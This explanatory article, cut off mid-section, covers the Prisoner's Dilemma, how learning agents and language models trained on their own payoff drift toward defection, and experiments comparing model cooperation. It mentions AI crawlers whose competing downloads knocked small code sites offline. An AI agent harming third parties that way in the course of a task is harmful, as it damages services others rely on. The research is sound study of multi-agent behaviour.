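# Why trained agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma: multi-agent reinforcement learning and language-model agents

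## The Prisoner's Dilemma and how agents are trained to play it

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied games of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker gave the game its name and the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to testify against each other. It is now the standard example of a social dilemma, a game in which individual gain conflicts with the welfare of the group.

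Researchers in artificial intelligence use the Prisoner's Dilemma to study what happens when agents that pursue their own payoff meet one another. Many of these agents are now language models, which receive the game as text and answer with moves. The concern is partly practical. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and together knocked some of the sites offline. This could happen without any operator intending it, because each crawler only had to download as much as it could.

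### One round

Both players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs below in his computer tournaments around 1980. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By convention, the payoffs are labeled T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, here 5; R (reward) for mutual cooperation, here 3; P (punishment) for mutual defection, here 1; and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector, here 0. Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Here taking turns would earn each player an average of 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from steady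 cooperation.

A best response is the choice that earns the most against a given co-player. If the co-player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the co-player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is the best response in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. It is also the best response when the co-player's choice is uncertain. If the co-player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + 4q, so defecting earns 1 + q more.

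Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the argument for defecting requires each player to know only its own payoffs. A perfect forecast of the co-player's move would not help, because defecting is the best reply to either move.

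### Many rounds

The argument for defecting weakens when the same two players meet again and can react to earlier rounds. Analysing such a repeated game requires a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payoff one round away counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away δ² times as much, and so on. Equivalently, δ can be read as the probability that the game continues after each round. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), or ten when δ is 0.9.

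Suppose the co-player follows the grim strategy, which cooperates until the first defection against it and then defects forever. Cooperating with it brings 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting brings 5 once and 1 in every round after that, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes the same threshold as g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, measured in units of R − P. With the payoffs above, g is 1. A player who defects gains 2 in the present round and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation holds only if the player values all later rounds together at least as much as the present one.

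Tit-for-tat is more forgiving: it cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. One cooperative move is enough to restore its cooperation, and this makes it a little easier to cheat. Since only the last move counts, three plans cover everything worth trying against it: cooperate always, defect always, or alternate between defecting and making up. Alternating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − δ²). The totals at three discount factors are:

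| Plan against tit-for-tat | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.75 | 7.50 | 30.00 |
| Always defect | 5.25 | 6.50 | 14.00 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5.21 | 7.81 | 26.32 |

Steady cooperation does at least as well as alternation when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. In general, this threshold is (T − R)/(R − S). When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, cooperation is the best response to grim but not to tit-for-tat. These numbers depend on the payoff table. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which make both thresholds 1/2.

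Both calculations assume that the player knows which strategy it faces. Andres works out the case where it does not. If the co-player is equally likely to follow grim or to always defect, a player that cooperates first may get the sucker's payoff, S, and the threshold for grim rises from 0.5 to 0.6 with the payoffs used here. In laboratory experiments with people, Andres found that a higher S did raise cooperation. The simple threshold cannot explain this result because it does not depend on S.

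Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however high the discount factor δ is, because the best response to a co-player that always defects is to always defect. Two players using tit-for-tat are also in equilibrium when δ is high enough. There are many other equilibria, in which players cooperate in anywhere from none to all of the rounds. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible for self-interested players, but which equilibrium they reach depends on their initial strategies and how they adjust them.

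### Why a known last round matters

Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so it is an ordinary one-round dilemma and both defect. Both foresee this, so no move in round nine can affect round ten, and round nine becomes a one-round dilemma too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both players defect throughout. Game theorists call this backward induction. It still works if the game may stop sooner, as long as there is an agreed upper limit on the number of rounds. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues let chance decide after each round whether another follows.

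People do not behave this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. The proof assumes that each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Even after the other player has cooperated for eight rounds in a row, a player must still expect them to defect in the ninth. A slight doubt about any of this can make cooperation worthwhile.

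Learning agents could reach the same conclusion in steps, without going through the proof. Against tit-for-tat in a ten-round game at δ = 0.9, the best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which raises the total by about 4 per cent, from 19.54 to 20.31. Defecting in round nine as well would lower the total, since tit-for-tat would retaliate in round ten. It becomes worthwhile only after the co-player has also learned to defect in round ten. Full unravelling therefore requires a series of such changes, each bringing a modest gain. That may be one reason why Piche and colleagues, who trained language models on ten-round games, saw no difference in practice between games of fixed and random length.

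### Learning from payoffs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical score. The agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. In these games, the situation is mostly the record of earlier rounds, and the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters. After each round, the agent receives a reward, which here is its payoff from the table. The return of a move is the discounted sum of the rewards from that round onward, so retaliation in round four lowers the return of the defection in round three that provoked it.

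A return of 12 means little by itself, since it may be excellent after one history and poor after another. Training methods therefore use the advantage: how much better a move turned out than the policy's average result in that situation. A policy gradient method then changes the parameters by an amount proportional to

advantage × (the direction that makes the chosen move more probable),

added up over all rounds and averaged over many games. A positive advantage makes the move more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. The oldest method of this family, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE of 1992, already works like this. Later methods mostly differ in how they estimate the advantage and how far they let the policy move in one step.

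All this works well when the agent's environment stays fixed, but a second learner changes it. With δ = 0.9 and a co-player using tit-for-tat, steady cooperation is worth 30 and steady defection 14. If the co-player's own training then turns it into an unconditional defector, steady cooperation is worth 0 and steady defection 10. The rules and payoffs are the same, but what the agent learned from earlier games is now wrong. Researchers call this non-stationarity. The second learner faces the same problem, because it learns from the moves of an agent that is also changing.

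In naive multi-agent training, each agent maximises its own payoff and treats the other as a fixed part of the environment. When Piche and colleagues trained several families of language models this way, the models ended up defecting against each other, even though the discount factor of 0.9 was well above both thresholds.

### How a language model becomes a player

A language model needs little setup to play the game. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens*, put the rules and the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in a prompt, supplied the earlier rounds as chat messages, and asked the model to pick one of the two moves. Some games ran for 50 rounds, and the players knew this. The others had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, which corresponds to δ = 0.95 and an average of 20 rounds.

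The wording of the prompt is a weak point of the method. Singh and colleagues note that a prompt praising defection would heavily bias the result, and they tried several versions and chose the most stable one. A model has also very likely read about the Prisoner's Dilemma many times, so a cooperative answer may come more from memory of the literature than from weighing the payoffs. Piche and colleagues left the game's name out of the prompt and called the moves A and B, though a model could still recognise the payoff table.

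A prompted model of this kind has learned nothing from playing. To train it, the researcher has it play many complete games, computes the returns, and adjusts the model to make text that led to good returns more probable. Piche and colleagues trained each model this way by having it play against itself. They left the original network unchanged and trained a small set of added parameters. They gave every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote in a turn the same credit as the move made in that turn.

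Training still requires an estimate of the advantage. One could train a second network to predict returns, but such predictors have been unreliable for language models, and group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use one. In GRPO's usual form, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward. This would take a lot of computation in conversations with many turns, because every turn creates new histories and each history would need its own group. Piche and colleagues therefore compare whole games that share the same random starting conditions. A game's advantage at a given round is its return from that round onward minus the average of the same quantity across the other games in the group.

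An agent that plays four one-round games might receive payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each game's score is its payoff minus the average payoff of the other three, so the game with a payoff of 5 scores 5 − 1.33 = +3.67. The others score +1, −1.67 and −3. In this sample, mutual cooperation (payoff 3) gets a positive score and mutual defection (payoff 1) a negative one, but the agent's two defections average +1 and its two cooperative moves average −1.

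The comparison is rough in longer games. Round six of a game in which cooperation has broken down may be compared with round six of games in which both players have always cooperated, so a sensible move in a bad position can get a low score. This adds noise, which takes more games to average out, but it does not bias training, because the other games' results do not depend on the move being scored.

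### Cooperating, being exploited and earning

Reports on these experiments often conflate three measurements: how often an agent cooperates, whether a co-player can exploit it, and how much it earns. Three simple strategies are enough to show how these differ. The table gives the row player's average payoff per round over ten rounds, without discounting.

| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
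|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

An agent that always cooperates has a perfect cooperation rate but earns nothing against a defector. Always defecting prevents exploitation but earns only 1 against another defector. Tit-for-tat cooperates with agents that cooperate, and a defector can exploit it only in the first round.

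A cooperation rate is hard to interpret without knowing who the co-player was. An agent that protects itself should have a low rate against defectors. A demanding test of whether an agent can be exploited is to freeze it and train a new agent to earn as much as possible against it. Piche and colleagues did this to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in a bargaining game with messages. The new agent's payoff rose over training while the frozen model's fell.

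A strategy's earnings depend just as much on which other strategies it plays against. Tit-for-tat never outscores its co-player in a match, but it won both of Axelrod's tournaments because it and the other entrants so often cooperated and earned 3 each. In a close replication about twenty years later, it came fourteenth out of fifty. Averages over both players can also mislead. If one player always defects and the other always cooperates, the pair averages 2.5 a round, which is much closer to the 3 of full cooperation than to the 1 of mutual defection, even though the cooperator earns nothing.

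## How language models play before any training on games

Experiments that simply prompt a released language model to play a social dilemma became common around 2023, and their results range from almost constant cooperation to almost constant defection. The results differ because companies have replaced the models several times since then, and because the experiments vary in length, wording and co-players even when all of them are called the Prisoner's Dilemma.

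### Early chat models

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each game had 100 rounds and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included the number of rounds and an instruction to collect as many points as possible in the long run. The model played against a program that cooperated with a fixed probability, whatever the model did. The researchers varied this probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games at each setting.

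The researchers first checked that the models understood the game, asking for example what the lowest payoff was or what a player had done in round five. On most questions, the models were right 80 to 100 per cent of the time. Llama 2's play also depended on how much of the game's history the prompt included. Against a program that always defected, it switched to defection within about ten rounds. But when the prompt contained the whole history, it drifted back towards cooperation, and after round 50 it was cooperating fully. Showing only the last ten rounds prevented this. Most earlier experiments had stopped after ten rounds or fewer, so they were too short to reveal this drift.

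The three models responded differently to the co-player's cooperation rate:

- Llama 2 almost never cooperated when the rate was below 40 per cent, and switched quickly to cooperation when it passed 60 to 70 per cent.
- GPT-3.5 changed gradually. It cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds with mostly hostile co-players, and fell short of full cooperation even with one that always cooperated.
- Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds with any co-player that sometimes defected, and in nearly all rounds with one that never did.

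Llama 3's pattern is roughly what the grim strategy would produce. Against a co-player that cooperates 90 per cent of the time, grim cooperates for ten rounds on average, until the co-player first defects, and then defects for the remaining ninety.

The comparison with people is weaker than the title suggests. Fontana and colleagues took the human results from earlier laboratory studies, in which people played against other people and mostly defected when games were short and the temptation to defect was large. The models instead faced a co-player that often defected, and they usually began by cooperating. That fairly describes how the models played, but it doesn't show that people would have been less cooperative against the same co-player.

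Cooperation also had no strategic value in this experiment, because the program never reacted to Llama 2's moves. Against a co-player that cooperates 70 per cent of the time, cooperating earns an average of 2.1 points a round and defecting earns 3.8, so Llama 2 gave up an average of 1.7 points each time it cooperated.

### Models trained to reason

In late 2024, companies began releasing reasoning models, which they train to write out their reasoning at length before answering. Two studies from early 2025 found that these models cooperated less than language models without this training.

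Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested models on single decisions. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player had 100 points and either kept them or gave them to the partner, who received double. The possible payoffs were therefore 300, 200, 100 and 0 points. In their public goods game, four players each had 100 points and chose whether to contribute them to a common pot, which was doubled and split equally, so a player's own contribution of 100 points returned only 50 to that player. The prompts included neither the games' names nor a goal. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials, first without and then with reasoning.

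| Models compared | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on (Anthropic) | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every row, but some rows are more informative than others. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models, and Li and Shirado had to assume that models from the same family share most of their training. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma even without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the cleanest comparison because it is one model with reasoning switched on or off, and it shows by far the smallest change from a high starting point.

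Another experiment also kept the model fixed, requiring GPT-4o to write a set number of reasoning steps before choosing in the public goods game. It cooperated 96 per cent of the time with no extra steps and 33 per cent with fifteen, and most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. When the researchers instead asked it to reflect on its first answer and respond again, cooperation fell by 58 per cent.

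These tests isolate the effect of reasoning while answering, which is different from the effect of training a model to reason. The procedure may also have biased the answers. In one example, the fifth step GPT-4o generated was to ensure self-interest, a goal the prompt did not include. Asking a model to respond again can also suggest that its first answer was wrong.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6, so if all seven shared one pot, each token a player contributed returned about 0.23 tokens to that player. Each round, the agents also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could not. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

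| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

The last five rows are the reasoning models, and all of them contributed less than the first four. However, all five come from OpenAI, while the others come from three companies, so anything peculiar to OpenAI's training in that period would look like an effect of reasoning. o3-mini's average contribution also rose with the amount of reasoning, which suggests that reasoning doesn't lower contributions. That trend is uncertain because the high-effort setting had only one run, and its agents were split between large contributors and free-riders. The agents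 in that run also punished each other so much that they earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed.

Neither study, then, separates the effect of reasoning training from the effects of other differences between models. Together they are good evidence that extra reasoning can lower cooperation in some models when nobody has given them a goal. Claude's result suggests that the drop can also be very small.

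Li and Shirado had two copies of GPT-4o and two of o1 play a ten-round public goods game together. Cooperation fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50 per cent. GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on, while o1 cooperated somewhat more. Choosing between the two models resembles a social dilemma, because o1 earned more than GPT-4o within a mixed group by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

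### Larger models

A short forum post, *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, seems to contradict these results. Its author had more than 100 models play one another in about 10,000 repeated games, and reports that larger models defect less than smaller ones from the same series. Comparing models within a series is useful because they usually have the same maker and similar training.

The evidence behind it is hard to judge because the post gives no defection rates, prompt, game length or margin of error. The 100 models form 4,950 possible pairs, so each pair met only about twice, although each model played around 200 games. The post describes one model, GLM-4.5, as often reaching draws through persuasion, so the players apparently exchanged messages, which could itself affect cooperation. The post also ranks models by wins and draws. A player can win a match only by defecting more often than the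 co-player, so if the prompt presented the game as a contest, it would have encouraged defection.

That finding, even if it is right, is about size, and a company can train a model to reason without making it larger. Better documented evidence on size is mixed. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on high-stakes stories structured as simple games, with each model playing both sides. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, both sides cooperated 49 per cent of the time with GPT-5 Nano and 66 per cent with the larger GPT-5 Mini. The rate was 77 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B and 84 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. For Qwen3, it fell from 27 per cent with 8 billion parameters to 13 per cent with 30 billion. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between general capability and good joint outcomes.

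### Stories and bare payoffs

The benchmark's scenarios are based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. GPT-5.1 picked out the risks that involve several actors, matched them to games, wrote the scenarios and filtered out weak ones. This left 1,535 scenarios, including 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas. An automatic check found that the payoffs were in the right order in 99.7 per cent of them all. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits.

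Averaged over the 15 models, both sides cooperated in 47 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories. The rates ranged from 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. They count only stories in which both sides cooperated, so they look lower than the individual rates in other studies. For example, if each side independently cooperated 77 per cent of the time, both would cooperate in 59 per cent of stories, which is GPT-5.2's rate.

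Cobben and colleagues then added numerical payoffs to the stories. This lowered the rate of the best joint outcome by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst result for both players. The rate fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and a few others, but barely changed for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, while Grok cooperated more. When the researchers gave the models only the payoffs, without the stories, the models chose the Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91 per cent of the time.

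Adding a story to the game changes the problem, because only points are at stake in the bare game. A model's choices in the bare game therefore don't necessarily show its real disposition. A model that advises a minister to limit autonomous weapons may be avoiding a dangerous recommendation, whatever the rival does. An analysis of four models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Concern for overall welfare and AI safety was more common when both sides did well, and maximising one's own payoff was more common when they did not.

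### Groups of models and groups of people

The most direct comparisons with people give models the same game that people played. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used language models to repeat a large human experiment in which players in a network play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. A player earns 10 for defecting against a cooperator, 7 for mutual cooperation and nothing if the neighbour defects. Defection therefore earns more than cooperation only against a cooperator, so the incentive to defect is slightly weaker than in the standard game.

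The researchers first ran nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on a grid of 625 agents. Cooperation levels differed greatly between models. The researchers used Llama 4 for the remaining tests because its cooperation level was closest to the human average, so some of the later agreement with people results from this selection. The table gives the average share of cooperative moves, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

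| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Irregular network | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, neighbours reshuffled each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Irregular network, reshuffled each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Average cooperation differed by 4 to 9 points between people and the copies of Llama 4, and in both populations it fell early and then levelled off. Individual people varied widely in how much they cooperated, but the copies of Llama 4 mostly behaved alike, except on the irregular network, where they varied almost as much as people did. The agents also reacted differently from people to their neighbours' earlier moves. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some of the variation closer to the human data, but the difference in reactions remained. A population of agents can therefore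 produce a realistic overall level of cooperation even when its members behave quite unlike people, so it would be risky to use that overall level to predict how the group would respond to an unusual player.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) also matched its prompts to human experiments and found that open models generally cooperated more than people did. When partners changed from round to round, people cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, close to the 29 and 32 per cent in the reshuffled networks above, although the experiments differed. The models ranged from 24 per cent to over 80, with several above 80, so whether a model cooperates more than people do depends heavily on the model.

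### Why the results differ

The number of rounds explains some of the contrasts. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3 of 100 single Prisoner's Dilemmas and 23 of 100 single public goods games, but it contributed 72 per cent of its tokens in a 15-round public goods game, in which the agents could also reward and punish each other. Tewolde and colleagues found with CoopEval that recent models generally defect more in single games. But a model may not treat a single decision as a one-round game. Li and Shirado's prompts said that future interaction was uncertain, so a player could sensibly read the decision as the first of several.

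Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 was unforgiving after a single defection, but they noted that defection can be optimal when the number of rounds is known. A low cooperation rate in a game of announced length could therefore reflect backward induction rather than hostility.

The stated goal matters just as much when interpreting the results. Fontana and colleagues told their models to maximise points, so a model that defected against a random co-player was following instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left the goal out, as did Li and Shirado. A model that gave its points away in those experiments was not making a mistake, because nobody had told it that only its own points counted. The proof that defection is the best choice assumes that the payoffs include everything the player cares about.

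Most of these experiments change several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of naming the game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues came closest by redescribing their public goods game as a community project with the same rules. Free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69 to 46 per cent, while Llama 3.3 contributed almost everything under both descriptions. They ran the new version only once, and it replaced the technical vocabulary with words like "community" and "accountable", which may themselves increase cooperation.

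Behavior varies between model generations, but not in a consistent direction. Llama 3 was far less trusting than Llama 2, but Llama 3.3 was among the most cooperative models in both studies that included it. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated more in the GT-HarmBench stories than any of the later GPT-5 models. Results also become impossible to check when companies withdraw models. Two of the fifteen models in GT-HarmBench had been withdrawn before the researchers could repeat their runs.

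Memory of textbook game theory can lead a model to defect as well as to cooperate, and it is the hardest cause to establish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that agents in groups whose contributions collapsed mentioned Nash equilibrium strategy in 36 per cent of their explanations for how much they gave, compared with 4 per cent in cooperative groups. These agents could have been reciting, but a model can also work out from the rules that free-riding earns more. A better test would keep the familiar wording but change the payoffs so that cooperation earns more, in which case a model that was reciting would still defect.

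Li and Shirado suggest that the early cooperation may come from training on human feedback, which rewards considerate answers, and that reasoning methods may draw partly on programs built to win zero-sum games such as poker. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found some support for the first suggestion when they tested versions of Llama that others had modified to stop them refusing requests. These versions cooperated at different rates from the originals. If models learned to cooperate in training, later training for a different reward could remove that tendency.

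## Why training on an agent's own payoff leads to defection

When an agent learns only from its own payoff, a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma always pushes it towards defection. Repeated rounds can push it towards cooperation, but only if the co-player reacts strongly enough to the agent's moves. Both results follow from the payoff table and explain much of what researchers have found when training simple learning programs and, more recently, language models.

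### The pull in a single round

When the co-player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + 4q. An agent that cooperates with probability p therefore has an expected payoff of

3pq + (1 − p)(1 + 4q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

A policy gradient method moves p, the agent's probability of cooperating, in whichever direction raises the agent's expected payoff. The slope of that payoff in p is −(1 + q), where q is the co-player's probability of cooperating. The slope is negative for every q, so the method always lowers p. Each extra percentage point of cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 0.01 points a round against a co-player that never cooperates, 0.015 against one that cooperates half the time, and 0.02 against one that always cooperates. The pull towards defection is therefore strongest against the most cooperative co-player.

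Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the two motives behind this pull greed and fear. Greed is the gain from defecting against a cooperator (T − R = 2 here), and fear is the loss avoided by defecting against a defector (P − S = 1). The slope is the average of the two, weighted by how often the co-player cooperates. It gets steeper as q rises only because greed is larger than fear in this table.

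The co-player's payoff also rises by 4 − q for each unit of p. When q is 0.5, one more percentage point of cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 0.015 and raises the co-player's by 0.035. Naive training leaves out the co-player's gain. Two agents that both start at 0.5 earn 2.25 each. Each then follows the slope of its own payoff until both defect and earn 1, even though every step raised the agent's payoff against the co-player's policy at that moment.

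Starting from cooperation slows this down but doesn't change the direction. A policy usually computes p from an internal score that can take any value, and training changes that score in proportion to the slope multiplied by p(1 − p). When both agents cooperate 95 per cent of the time, this product is about 0.09, a quarter of its size at 50 per cent. An agent that almost always cooperates has little experience of the higher payoff from defection, and it learns faster as it defects more often.

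### How much reciprocity is enough

A naive agent can learn that defection provokes retaliation within a game, but it does not account for the co-player learning from that game and playing differently in the next one.

To see how much retaliation is needed, suppose the co-player cooperates with probability a after the agent cooperates and b after it defects. The difference a − b measures how strongly the co-player reciprocates. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a co-player that ignores the agent's moves. If the agent cooperates with probability p in every round, the co-player's long-run cooperation rate is q = pa + (1 − p)b.

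Raising p still costs the agent 1 + q directly. But it now also raises q at a rate of a − b, and each unit of q is worth 4 − p to the agent. In the long-run average, cooperating more pays only if

(a − b)(4 − p) > 1 + q.

When p and q are both 0.5, a − b has to be above 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. When both are 0.9, it has to be above 1.9/3.1, or about 0.61. The requirement rises toward 2/3 as both players near full cooperation. Discounting makes the condition stricter, because the co-player's reaction comes a round later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two requirements rise to 0.48 and 0.68.

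An agent can therefore earn more by defecting even when its co-player is weakly reciprocal. For example, if the co-player cooperates 95 per cent of the time after the agent cooperates and 60 per cent after the agent defects, always cooperating earns the agent 2.85 a round and always defecting earns 3.4. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, meets the condition everywhere, because the left side is then at least 3 and the right side at most 2.

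The co-player's reciprocity may not last either, because the co-player is learning too. Suppose the agent cooperates in 90 per cent of rounds, whatever the co-player does. The slope of the co-player's payoff with respect to its own cooperation is then −1.9. Nine tenths of the co-player's decisions come after a cooperative move, so the downward pull is 1.71 on a and only 0.19 on b. Unless a is already very close to 1, it falls faster than b and the co-player becomes less reciprocal. The co-player has a reason to keep rewarding cooperation only if the agent also reciprocates strongly. Cooperation can survive naive training when both agents are strongly reciprocal, but agents that start with random policies usually are not.

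### Experiments with simple learners

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each move in each situation. All of the agents learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy. They had much more trouble against another learner, partly because it kept adapting and partly because it had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation.

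The results of this work were more varied than later papers often suggest when they cite it as evidence that naive learners end up always defecting. Learners that remembered more rounds, stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, and kept experimenting for longer did better than the others.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports a clearer result, which later work uses as its baseline. Each agent's policy was five probabilities, which set how likely it was to cooperate in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The payoffs were 0, −1, −2 and −3, and the discount factor was 0.96. With these payoffs, greed and fear are both 1, and the condition above reduces to a − b > 0.52, whatever p and q are. A randomly chosen policy is as likely to have a negative a − b as a positive one,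 so few pairs start above 0.52.

Over 50 training runs, the naive learners' payoff averaged −1.98 a round, where mutual defection gives −2 and mutual cooperation −1. The standard deviation was 0.14, as it would be if 49 runs had ended in mutual defection and one in mutual cooperation. These agents followed the exact slope of their expected payoff, so noisy estimates can't explain the result. Agents that estimated the slope from sampled games also averaged −1.98.

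Foerster and colleagues found the same tendency in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid and pick up coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was its colour. Naive learners took every coin they could reach, and two agents that do this earn nothing on average.

Training did not lead to defection in every social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two games in which cooperation and defection are patterns of behavior that an agent has to learn. In Gathering, the agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other agent for a while. Firing earns no reward itself, but the remaining agent then has all the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents were aggressive where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and fairly peaceful where apples were plentiful.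 In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Agents learned to hunt together when this bonus was large.

When Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful against aggressive policies and recorded the payoffs, most of the Gathering settings that posed a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, as were some Wolfpack settings. Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behavior is to learn, which the payoff table doesn't include. In their account, the harder behavior is defection in Gathering, where an agent must hit a moving rival, and cooperation in Wolfpack, where agents must coordinate a hunt.

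A higher discount factor, which makes an agent value future rewards more, can encourage defection when defecting brings a delayed reward. In both of these games, agents with higher discount factors defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival takes time, and only afterward can the agent collect apples undisturbed. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, valuing the future makes cooperation easier to sustain because defecting can lead to later retaliation.

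### Training language models on their own payoff

Unlike these learners, many language models already cooperate before any training on games. Piche and colleagues tested whether this cooperation persists after naive training. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in three games of ten rounds each. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and disguised move names, and the other two involved dividing items.

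In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round without exchanging messages. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, depending on its kind. Both players can see all the values, and they value at least one kind differently. They simultaneously propose how many of each kind to keep. If their proposals for a kind add up to more than ten, each player gets a share in proportion to its proposal. The cooperative approach is to leave items to whoever values them more and split the rest equally.

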